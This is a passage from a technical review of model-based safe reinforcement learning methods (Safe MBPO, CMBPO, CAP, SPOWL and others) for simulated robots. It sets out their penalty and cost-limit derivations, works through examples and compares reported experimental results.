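$$-C\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = -\frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a $C$ of 1.5 is therefore equivalent to a single penalty of 150. The real episode still ends at the violation, but the algorithm uses this penalty as the value of the unsafe state when it trains the critic.

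### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas and colleagues choose $C$ so that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one. An unsafe action leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, while a safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever.

At best, an unsafe action brings the highest possible reward for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. Its value is at most

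$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\,\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

At worst, a safe action brings the lowest possible reward for ever, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The unsafe action is always worse if

$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\,\gamma^{H^*} < r_{\min}$$

and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

Suppose rewards range from −1 to 3 and $\gamma = 0.99$:

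| Steps until the violation, $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 142 |
| 25 | 2.14 | 214 |
| 100 | 7.93 | 793 |
| 500 | 606 | 60,600 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, because discounting shrinks later penalties more. This hardly matters for delays of 10 or 25 steps, but at 500 steps the penalty is much larger than any reward in the task.

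The derivation has a small error. The assumption counts $H^*$ from the irrecoverable state, but the agent takes one more step to reach it, so the exponent should be $H^* + 1$. This raises the first entry in the table from 1.42 to 1.47. The error will make no difference in most tasks, because the proof compares the most rewarding possible crash with the least rewarding possible safe trajectory.

The idea also works for a single penalty at the moment of failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the time to failure is bounded, some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes the best policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. In practice, though, a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

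The Safe MBPO result applies only when the designers tolerate no risk. Suppose an agent can either stay put for no reward or collect a reward and then fail, and the designers allow it to fail 10% of the time. The agent always fails if the penalty is below a certain threshold and never fails if it is above. At the threshold, every mixture of the two choices is equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 10% failure rate to any other. Constrained MBPO uses an explicit limit instead, which is better suited to tasks that allow some violations.

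### Acting on the worst prediction

The derivation so far requires exact Q-values, and the agent can't compute those without knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues therefore extend it to a model that returns a set $\hat{T}(s,a)$ of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The agent then assumes the worst of the candidates:

$$Q(s,a) = \tilde{r}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)}\; \max_{a'}\, Q(s',a')$$

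Here $\tilde{r}$ equals $-C$ in unsafe states and the ordinary reward elsewhere. Repeated updates converge to a single solution, as they do with an ordinary discounted Bellman equation. If the model is calibrated, this solution never overestimates an action's value, because the true next state is always among the candidates and the minimum over them cannot exceed that state's value.

The safety theorem states that if some action in a state has a worst-case value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe. The choice of $C$ puts the true value of every unsafe action below this threshold, and an action's worst-case value never exceeds its true value. Any action whose worst-case value reaches the threshold must therefore be safe, including the action with the highest worst-case value. With the rewards in the table, the threshold is −100.

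The theorem does not apply to states in which no action reaches the threshold. A model that always returns every state as a possible next state is calibrated, but every action then has a violation as its worst case. Thomas and colleagues expect the same problem in states far from the agent's experience, where a calibrated model would have to return a very large set of possible next states. They find it plausible that some action reaches the threshold in states from the replay buffer.

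Calibration is hard to obtain. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* bases its guarantee on a prior model with a known error bound and at least one policy that is safe under all the dynamics this bound allows. Its proof that the true dynamics lie within the model's error margins with high probability depends on that bound. An ordinary ensemble of neural networks has no such proof. Its members all learn from the same data, so they can agree and still be wrong.

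### Where the code departs from the proof

The mean predictions of the networks could serve as the set $\hat{T}(s,a)$, although a short list of predictions will almost never contain a robot's exact next state. Thomas and colleagues trained the critic on the average over the networks rather than the worst case, because the average worked better. They suspect that the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration.

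The difference can change which action the agent prefers. Suppose a car can either brake or speed up. All five networks in an ensemble predict that braking is worth 50. Four predict that speeding up leads to a clear road worth 200, and one predicts a collision worth −150. Under the worst-case rule, speeding up is worth −150, so the car brakes. Under the average, speeding up is worth $(4 \times 200 - 150)/5 = 130$, so the car speeds up, and it crashes if the lone network is right. The average would favour braking only if the collision were worth less than −550, which requires a $C$ above 5.5 rather than the 1.42 from the formula.

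The theorem also concerns a policy that always takes the highest-rated action, whereas Safe MBPO uses soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) analyses penalties combined with a reward for randomness, for finite sets of states and actions. The best policy then gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions arbitrarily small, and it makes the most likely action safe, but the penalty has to grow with the weight on randomness. Safe MBPO adjusts that weight automatically during training, and its formula for the penalty $C$ does not include it.

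Randomness in training also helps by drawing the policy away from states where few actions are safe. Massiani and colleagues trained policies for a pendulum and a hopper with more weight on randomness, then ran only the most likely action. Both coped with stronger disturbances, but the hopper moved more slowly, and some versions of it stood still.

Finally, the agent doesn't know the formula's $H^*$, $r_{\min}$ or $r_{\max}$, so the algorithm uses its own rollout length $H$ in place of $H^*$ and takes $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ from the rewards it has seen so far. If violations can take 25 steps to arrive and the rollouts last 10, the formula gives $C = 1.42$, but the theory requires 2.14. Longer rollouts would raise $C$ and reveal more distant violations, but prediction errors could also grow larger.

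### The training loop

Safe MBPO starts by collecting real data with a random policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Run an episode in the real environment with the current policy and add it to the replay buffer.
2. Retrain the ensemble on all the real data collected so far.
3. Recompute $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards observed.
4. Start imagined rollouts of $H$ steps from states in the replay buffer, and store them in a second buffer.
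5. Update the critic and the policy on a mixture of real and imagined transitions, using $-C/(1-\gamma)$ as the value of any unsafe state.

The experiments used $H = 10$, and imagined data made up 90% of each training batch. Each run took up to 72 hours on a single GPU.

Suppose the robot stumbled at step 600 of a real episode but stayed upright, and that state is now in the buffer. In a rollout from there, the current policy takes a long stride and the model predicts a fall at the seventh imagined step. The safety indicator marks the imagined state as unsafe, the critic lowers the value of the long stride, and the policy learns to take a shorter one without the real robot having to fall. This works only if the designers can supply a safety indicator that classifies imagined states as well as real ones.

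Safe MBPO relies on the policy itself to avoid violations and, unlike the three safety-critic methods, doesn't check actions before the robot carries them out. The trained policy therefore needs no separate safety component, unlike Recovery RL's task policy, but nothing blocks a bad action if the policy picks one. Thomas and colleagues considered planning with the model at every step instead, but objected that this may be too slow for real-time robot control and would optimise reward only over the short planning horizon.

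### When outcomes are partly random

The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix but did not test it.

In the sketch, a state and action are $p$-irrecoverable if even the best policy afterwards has a probability of at least $p$ of an eventual violation. The assumption about $H^*$ becomes a probability as well. From any $p$-irrecoverable state and action, the chance of a violation within $H$ steps is at least $q$, whatever the agent does. The main condition on the penalty is then

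$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1 - q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p}$$

Setting $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ recovers the original formula. For other values, the condition makes sense only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But according to the same appendix, $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which makes the denominator negative. With rewards from −1 to 3, no positive $C$ then satisfies the underlying inequality.

However, a larger $C$ also penalises the small risks that the designers were willing to accept. If forbidden actions are only slightly riskier than permitted ones, raising the penalty doesn't reliably separate them. The sketch works if there is a wide gap between the two. For example, if every action either has less than a 5% risk or leads to a violation within 10 steps with a probability of at least 90%, a $C$ of 2 is enough with the same rewards as before. But when a robot's movements are noisy,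 there will usually be actions in between. SQRL's assumption about small risks has the same problem.

### Four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested Safe MBPO on four simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Every violation ended the episode. For the cheetah, a violation meant touching the ground with its head, and for the others it meant falling over.

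The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step before a fall. Thomas and colleagues removed it because it already encodes the safety goal. A bonus of $b$ per step that stops at a fall is equivalent to a penalty of $b$ per step that starts at a fall, because the two differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. An alive bonus is therefore a hand-picked $C$, and Safe MBPO adds a rule for choosing its size. With rewards from −1 to 3 and violations up to 10 steps away, a bonus of 1 would be too small to satisfy that rule.

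The baselines were plain MBPO (equivalent to $C = 0$), MBPO with the alive bonus, SQRL, the model-free version of Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, and reward constrained policy optimisation, which subtracts a safety critic's estimate from the reward. Thomas and colleagues ran each algorithm with five seeds and plotted return against cumulative violations.

Safe MBPO matched or exceeded the returns of the model-free safe methods with far fewer violations. Part of this advantage probably comes from MBPO's speed, since an agent that needs fewer real steps to learn to walk has fewer chances to fall. But plain MBPO learned about as quickly and had more violations, so the penalty also seems to prevent falls.

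The comparison with Recovery RL is less conclusive, because Thomas and colleagues left out its planning version. SQRL may also have done worse than it could, because it used the discount and threshold tuned for Recovery RL.

All four tasks come from, or adapt, OpenAI Gym, a standard collection on which MBPO does well. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection with similar robots and the same physics engine. On six of them MBPO never improved on a random policy, while soft actor-critic without a model learned normally. Even for a single step, the model's error was above 100% of the size of the correct answer on the hopper tasks among those six and above 25% on the others, whereas in Gym it stayed well below 25%. Penalising imagined falls can't help much when the model's predictions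 are this inaccurate, so Safe MBPO's results may not carry over even to similar-looking tasks.

Thomas and colleagues also tested several fixed values of $C$ instead of computing it. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. This fits the warning in *Safe Value Functions* that a penalty that is harmless in theory can still hinder exploration.

### The violations that remain

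Safe MBPO reduces violations but does not eliminate them, and some result from the procedure itself. It collects its first data by running a random policy in the real environment, before it has a model for generating imagined rollouts. A legged robot that moves its joints at random will soon fall over. This is harmless for a simulated hopper, but for the car and the pedestrian, a violation at this stage would already be the catastrophe the method is meant to prevent.

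The next policy isn't much safer, because data from random flailing includes little of what happens during a long stride, and the model predicts poorly when the agent first tries to walk. The agent still has to learn which movements lead to a fall, probably in part from real falls. Later on, the agent can still commit a violation if the danger is more than 10 steps ahead, if averaging over the ensemble hides it, or if the policy samples an unlikely and unsafe action.

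Designers could avoid the random phase by starting from recorded data or an existing simulator, both of which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests as sources of prior knowledge. The recordings would need to include movements similar to those the agent will try, or the model's predictions will again be unreliable. Thomas and colleagues mention one earlier method that had no violations during training, but it relied on outside interventions whenever the agent reached a dangerous state.

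## Constrained MBPO: cost limits inside a learned model

Safe MBPO's penalty suits tasks where no violations are acceptable. Other tasks can allow some, such as up to ten unsafe steps per episode. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) therefore treat safety as a limit on expected cost, separate from the reward, as in any CMDP. Their algorithm, CMBPO, trains its policy largely on imagined rollouts, as Safe MBPO does.

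A cost limit requires a more accurate learned model than a penalty does, because the predicted total cost has to be about right as well as the ranking of actions. If a model overstates the value of every action by the same amount, the agent still picks the right one. But if the limit is 10 and the model predicts a cost of 8 for a policy whose true cost is 15, the agent accepts a policy that breaks the constraint.

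### How far real cost can exceed predicted cost

Zanger and colleagues avoid relying on the model for a policy's total cost. They start from the current policy's cost in the real environment and use the model only to predict how much a change of policy would add. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi'$ a candidate to replace it, their bound is

$$J_c(\pi') \;\le\; J_c(\pi) + \frac{L_c(\pi')}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\,\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

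Here $L_c(\pi')$ is the predicted change, which is the average cost advantage of the candidate's actions in the states that the current policy visits inside the model. The last term is a margin for whatever the prediction misses, with

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\pi\,\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\,\epsilon_m\big)$$

This margin depends on three quantities. $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest error in predicting what happens next. $\delta$ is the largest jump in estimated cost across a single step, which is large when one action can raise the expected future cost sharply.

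Every term in $\epsilon$ has $\epsilon_\pi$ as a factor, so the margin shrinks to zero as the policy change does. This is because an unchanged policy has the same cost as before, however inaccurate the model is. Small updates therefore protect the agent against both model errors and unexpected behaviour from the new policy.

Taken literally, though, the bound is far too loose to certify that a policy meets its cost limit. CMBPO discounts cost by 0.97 per step and keeps the average KL divergence between successive policies near 0.01, which corresponds to an $\epsilon_\pi$ of about 0.07. Suppose this holds in every state, the model error $\epsilon_m$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1. The margin is then about 83, while no policy's discounted cost can exceed 33 if each step costs at most 1. Even with a perfect model, the margin would be 22, more than twice the cost limit of 10 used in the experiments.

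Zanger and colleagues use the bound to decide which quantities the algorithm should keep small. They don't enforce it directly, because nobody can compute the largest error over all states and actions, and a penalty based on that error might hardly let the policy change.

### Turning the bound into an update rule

The practical version replaces the largest errors with averages and limits each one separately:

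$$\max_{\pi'}\; L(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} J_c(\pi) + \dfrac{L_c(\pi')}{1-\gamma} \le d \\[2mm] \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le d_\pi \\[1mm] \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_m)\big] \le d_m \end{cases}$$

$L(\pi')$ is the predicted change in reward, $P$ is the real dynamics, and $P_m$ is the model's dynamics. The constraints limit the cost, the change in policy and the model's error.

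The cost constraint no longer includes the margin $4\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the current policy costs 8 and the limit is 10, an update may add a predicted cost of 2 and reach the limit exactly. Any underestimate then puts the real cost over the limit. The other two constraints make large underestimates less likely, but they don't leave a margin for them.

Without the constraint on the model's error, this is the problem that constrained policy optimisation (CPO) solves. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a similar guarantee for learning without a model. In that guarantee too, the penalty for changing the policy becomes very steep when the discount factor is close to 1, so CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region, which allows larger steps.

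Each CPO update solves a simplified problem. Close to the current policy, reward and cost change roughly in proportion to the change $x$ in the network's weights, while the KL divergence grows roughly with its square:

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^\top x \le d - J_c(\pi), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le d_\pi$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix $H$ describes how fast the policy changes as the weights move in each direction. The second constraint defines an ellipsoid around the current weights. The cost limit excludes part of this ellipsoid, and CPO looks for the point with the highest reward in the rest. It recalculates the Lagrange multipliers at every update, so it doesn't have to wait for a penalty weight to rise while violations accumulate.

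### Relying less on the model when it is unsure

The agent can't directly enforce the constraint on the model's error because it doesn't know the real dynamics. Zanger and colleagues substitute ensemble disagreement, the average KL divergence between the predictions of every pair of networks. For the same gap between predictions, the divergence is larger when the predicted standard deviations are smaller. If two networks predict positions 1 centimetre apart, the divergence is 0.5 when both standard deviations are 1 centimetre and 50 when both are 1 millimetre.

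CMBPO reduces its reliance on the model in two ways. One is to mix real transitions into the training data. If $\alpha$ is the share of real data and $\bar{D}$ the average disagreement on imagined data, the algorithm picks $\alpha$ so that

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar{D} \le d_m$$

To set $d_m$, the designers choose an initial share of real data, 40% in one of the tasks, and the algorithm measures the disagreement of a newly trained ensemble on data from an untrained policy. If that disagreement is 1, the limit is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. If disagreement later doubles to 2, the share of real data has to rise to 70%. If disagreement falls to 0.6, the constraint no longer requires any real data.

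The other is to stop an imagined rollout once its accumulated disagreement passes a limit $d_H$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h} D(s_t, a_t) \le d_H$$

Here the designers choose an initial rollout length of 5 or 7 steps, and the algorithm sets $d_H$ to the disagreement that builds up over that many steps. With $d_H = 5$, a rollout can run for 20 steps where the networks disagree by 0.25 per step, but only for 2 where they disagree by 2.5. Rollouts start from states in the replay buffer, as in MBPO, but favour episodes recorded under policies similar to the current one.

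Adding real data reduces the share of imagined transitions the agent learns from, but those that remain are as wrong as before. An average limit can also hide errors where they matter most. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such models fail, points out that good calibration on average doesn't prove good calibration on the plans an agent selects, because the agent keeps choosing those with the most attractive predictions.

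Later work also gives reasons to doubt CMBPO's stopping rule. CMBPO sets its limit on accumulated uncertainty once, at the start of training. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* tested fixed thresholds for stopping rollouts in a method without safety constraints, and learning became unstable because the policy exploited the model's errors. A threshold that adjusted during training worked better. CMBPO also checks only the running total, so a very uncertain prediction can pass if it comes early in the rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits both the uncertainty of each step and the total along the rollout.

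Neither refinement helps when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) tested the self-adjusting threshold on the MBPO failures that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had identified, and found that the threshold still admitted imagined transitions that harmed the policy.

CMBPO may also miss some dangers because each network predicts a range of outcomes but the rollouts use only the mean, which Zanger and colleagues found more stable. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor slides left half the time and right half the time. The mean prediction is that it goes straight ahead, which could take it safely between two obstacles when the real robot would hit one of them.

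### Three locomotion tasks

Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on three simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 10. In AntSafe, a four-legged ant runs past walls that it can knock over. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall and for toppling over. In HalfCheetahSafe, a two-legged cheetah must keep its distance from a moving object ahead. In AntCircle, the ant runs around a circle without leaving a safe corridor. The comparison included CPO, as well as Lagrangian versions of two other model-free methods, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO. Unconstrained TRPO exceeded the cost limit on every task.

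CMBPO reached about the same final returns as the model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real steps. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, each method incurred before it had a policy that met the cost limit and earned a set return.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
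| AntCircle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

On the two ant tasks, CMBPO incurred at least 14 times less cost than any baseline, but on the cheetah it incurred only 1.7 times less than CPO. If it also needed at least ten times fewer steps there, it must have incurred several times more cost per step than CPO. This fits the training curves, in which CMBPO stayed within the cost limit somewhat less consistently than the safe baselines, although it ended with safe policies. Zanger and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to poor estimates of the cost advantage early in training, which affect short imagined rollouts more than full episodes.

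Shorter training can therefore lower the total cost even when the agent behaves less safely at each step. This trade-off is acceptable if the cost is wear on a robot's joints, but not if the first violation destroys the robot. Even CMBPO's best result, on AntSafe, includes about 18,000 unsafe steps.

The averages come from four random seeds for CMBPO and two for each baseline. That is too few to rank methods with similar results, but the gaps on the ant tasks are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

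An ablation on the ant tasks replaced adaptive mixing and the adaptive stopping rule with fixed alternatives. One variant kept the share of real data at 3% or 5%, and others lengthened rollouts on a schedule, from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25. These settings were all found by a search for good values. The full method still did best on both reward and constraint satisfaction, and most of the benefit seemed to come from the stopping rule. With scheduled lengths, the agent's value estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The effect of adaptive mixing was less clear because results on AntCircle varied widely between runs.

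The ablation also shows why no single rollout length works well. A short rollout contains little model error, but the agent must use a critic that is still learning to estimate everything after the last step. A long rollout depends less on the critic but more on the model.

CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a collection of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals or move objects while avoiding hazards. Zanger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The robots' sensors reveal only part of the situation, and the readings are strongly correlated, whereas CMBPO's networks treat the uncertainty in each reading as independent. They consider this the main limitation of their approach.

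### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

CMBPO uses uncertainty to decide how far to rely on the model, but an uncertain prediction doesn't count as a more dangerous one. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) argues that this wastes information when accurate predictions are rare, and that an agent could instead be pessimistic about cost. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind, called CAP. It raises the predicted cost of each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty $u$ and applies the limit to the inflated total:

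$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le d$$

Suppose the limit is 10 and a plan has a predicted cost of 8 and a total uncertainty of 5. The inflated cost is 9 if the weight $\kappa$ is 0.2, so the agent accepts the plan, but it is 13 if $\kappa$ is 1, so the agent rejects it. CAP restores the margin that CMBPO dropped from its cost constraint, and the margin is widest where the model's uncertainty is greatest.

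For problems with a small, finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable margin keeps every policy within the real cost limit throughout training. If $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, the uncertainty is

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{p}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of training episodes and $p$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The theorem also fixes the weight, at roughly the largest future cost that any policy could have. The argument has two parts. The real cost of a policy can exceed its predicted cost by at most this weight times the model's error along the way, and $u$ is very likely to be larger than that error everywhere.

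Ma and colleagues admit that this margin is so conservative that it may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. Their own test problem has 64 squares, four actions and 30 rounds of 500 samples, which gives about 59 samples for each combination of square and action if they are evenly spread. With $p$ at 5%, the formula then gives an uncertainty of 1.35 at the end of training, although the error it is meant to bound cannot exceed 1.

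In practice CAP sets the weight by feedback. After each episode the agent compares its real cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

The rule has the same form as the update for a Lagrange multiplier, but it adjusts how heavily the agent penalises uncertainty in its own predictions. A Lagrange multiplier instead adjusts how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a known cost. CAP's weight therefore has no effect where the model is certain. Like a multiplier, it rises only after a high-cost episode.

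On the grid of 64 squares, Ma and colleagues counted how many of the 30 policies in each run broke the limit, and averaged the count over 100 runs. The average was 10.2 without a margin, 0.7 with the best fixed weight, and zero with CAP, which also earned more reward than any version with a fixed margin. The theorem doesn't cover CAP's result, because it came from the feedback rule. The appendix also reports that CAP's first policies earned more on average than the best policy that respects the limit. Unless noise in the measurements explains the difference, some of those policies must have broken the limit, so the count of zero may leave out the first round.

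The version for larger problems plans with the model at every step, much as Recovery RL's planner does, but it keeps the action sequences with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. If too few meet the limit, it keeps those with the lowest cost. Its measure of uncertainty is only a heuristic. For robots with ordinary sensors, this measure is the largest spread that any single network predicts, which mainly reflects randomness in the environment, so the method adds little extra cost when the networks are confidently wrong.

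Ma and colleagues tested this version on a simulated cheetah that had to stay below half its normal running speed. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps.

| Method | Real steps | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| FOCOPS (constrained, model-free) | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
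| PPO without a constraint | 1,000,000 | 2,791 | 297 | 378 of 1,000 |

After 100,000 steps, the two constrained model-free methods had no violations either, but only because they had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit.

On the same task, a fixed weight of 0.1 put 70 of the 100 episodes over the limit. Raising it to 1 kept every episode within the limit but earned a quarter less reward than CAP, which adjusts its weight from feedback. If a single violation were catastrophic, the fixed weight of 1 would have been the better choice, but designers would have to know to choose that value before the first episode.

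The other test was a racing game in which the agent saw only images and was never supposed to skid. CAP skidded in 93 of its 200 episodes. In their first 200 episodes, FOCOPS skidded in 172 and PPO-Lagrangian in 101, mostly because PPO-Lagrangian learned to stand still. With a limit of zero, the real cost can never fall below the limit, so CAP's weight can only stay the same or rise. This makes the agent more cautious over time, which is appropriate when violations are catastrophic, but the weight rises only after violations occur.

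*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the same idea and proves that exploration stays safe and that the agent's average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a calibrated model, as the one for Safe MBPO does, and allows for uncertainty about both the cost function and the dynamics.

### Taking a learned model to Safety Gym

Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, addressed the tasks where CMBPO had struggled. Their method runs PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on imagined rollouts from an ensemble of eight networks. It keeps training in the model as long as each new policy earns more reward than the last in at least four of the six best networks, and otherwise collects new real data. This check covers only reward, so it does not detect when the networks disagree about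 cost.

A cost limit set for real episodes is too loose for imagined rollouts, which are shorter. In Jayant and Bhatnagar's experiments, real episodes last 750 steps with a cost limit of 18, but rollouts last only 80 steps. Under the same limit, an agent could incur a cost of 18 in 80 steps, or about 170 per real episode. Scaling the limit to the rollout length gives 1.9, but they found that this still led to violations, which they attribute to errors in the model. They settled on a limit of 0.36, about a fifth of the proportional one. A stricter limit lowers the real cost, but past a certain point it also greatly reduces reward.

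The starting states may partly explain why the proportional limit was too loose. CMBPO starts its rollouts from states throughout past episodes, whereas Jayant and Bhatnagar start theirs at the beginning of an episode. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which introduces another model-based method, notes that agents in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, begin each episode in a safe region away from obstacles. If the same holds here, the first 80 steps are safer than the rest, and a rollout of only those steps underestimates the cost of a whole episode even if the model is perfect.

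Jayant and Bhatnagar tested the method with eight seeds on two tasks where a simple point-shaped robot or a car had to reach a goal among 15 hazards. It matched the reward of the model-free PPO-Lagrangian method after 450,000 real steps instead of about 2 million, met the cost limit, and had about 60% fewer violations during training. Part of its success on Safety Gym comes from modified sensor readings that make the dynamics easier to learn. Although the method used fewer real steps, it needed far more computation. Training took about six hours, whereas PPO-Lagrangian converged in 14 minutes.

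The method failed on DoggoGoal, in which a four-legged robot with 12 joint controls has to reach a goal. Its final average reward was −0.7, compared with 1.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.3 for PPO without a constraint. Jayant and Bhatnagar connect this failure to a conflict between safety and model learning. A cautious agent visits fewer kinds of states, so its model has less varied data to learn from. On the point robot's task, the model's error on data held back from training fell more slowly when the agent was constrained. The effect was stronger on harder robots such as the four-legged one. Caution can therefore worsen the model that the agent needs to tell which unfamiliar actions are safe.

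### Choosing between the plan and the policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, let the agent decide at every step whether to act on the model's advice. Their method, SPOWL, has a policy trained with a form of Lagrangian penalty and a planner that looks three steps ahead in a learned model. (The model predicts a compressed description of the state, along with rewards and costs, instead of the sensor readings themselves.) Both propose an action. The agent follows the planner only if its critics rate the planned action at least as rewarding as the policy's and no more costly:

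$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{plan}}) \ge Q(s,a_\pi) \ \text{ and } \ Q^c(s,a_{\text{plan}}) \le Q^c(s,a_\pi) \\ a_\pi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SPOWL also adapts the planner's cost limit. Fixed limits worked badly in Latyshev and colleagues' tests. Early in training, the critic predicts high costs because the policy is unsafe, so a strict limit blocks almost every plan and the agent stops exploring. A looser limit led to a steep rise in violations. SPOWL instead sets the limit to the average predicted cost of action sequences from the current policy, and searches for plans that are at least as safe and as rewarding. The limit tightens as the policy becomes safer.

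The method was most useful where neither the planner nor the policy was reliable alone. The planner learned quickly on simple tasks, but on DoggoGoal the policy improved much sooner than the planner. In the tasks where Latyshev and colleagues tracked how often the agent used each one, it took more than 60% of its actions from the planner.

After 5 million steps on DoggoGoal, SPOWL earned a reward of 19.0 with an average cost of 0.3 per episode. An unconstrained planner earned 27.9 at a cost of 72.6, and SafeDreamer earned 1.1 at no cost. Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned this task, but they report a reward of 0 for all of them in their results table. SPOWL also had the highest reward of the safe methods on the other six tasks, apart from a near-tie on one that required pressing buttons. Its average cost on those six tasks ranged from 1.0 to 5.4 per episode.

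SPOWL decides whether to switch by comparing the risk of the policy's proposal with that of the plan, and it sets no fixed limit on risk. If the policy is about to drive into an obstacle, a plan passes the test even if it is only slightly less likely to hit that obstacle. The same critic rates both proposals, so a hazard it has not learned about affects neither rating.

The low final costs also exclude those incurred during training. During training on DoggoGoal, SPOWL incurred an average cost of 0.029 per step, or about 143,000 over the 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training, before a good policy emerges, and say they aim to reduce them next.

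## What per-step safety labels the methods need, and who supplies them

Every algorithm described so far depends on a signal that marks unsafe states. A simulator can provide this signal without extra labelling, because it already tracks where the robot is and what it touches. On a real machine, a sensor, a formula or a person has to supply it. The main methods differ in how much of it they need.

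| Method | Signal | States it must cover | Needed before learning the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | Unsafe or not | Every state visited in pre-training | An easier version of the task in which the agent may fail |
| Recovery RL | Unsafe or not | Every visited state and every recorded transition | Offline data with violations (363 to 3,466 in the published tasks) |
| Conservative safety critics | Failure or not | Every visited state | Nothing, though labelled transitions help |
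| Safe MBPO | A function that returns unsafe or not | Any state, including imagined ones | The function itself |
| CMBPO | A function that returns a cost, and another that determines when an episode ends | Any state and action, including imagined ones | The functions themselves |

None of the five needs a list of irrecoverable states.

### When one fact labels a whole episode

Labelling each step for the three safety-critic methods takes almost no work if every violation ends the episode. Suppose a walking robot's run stops as soon as it falls. If it falls at step 340, the labels are 339 zeros followed by a one. If it reaches the time limit without falling, they are all zeros. To label every step, someone only has to record whether the run ended in a fall or ran out of time.

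The experiments on SQRL, Recovery RL and Safe MBPO all work this way, so they reveal little about what labels would cost elsewhere.

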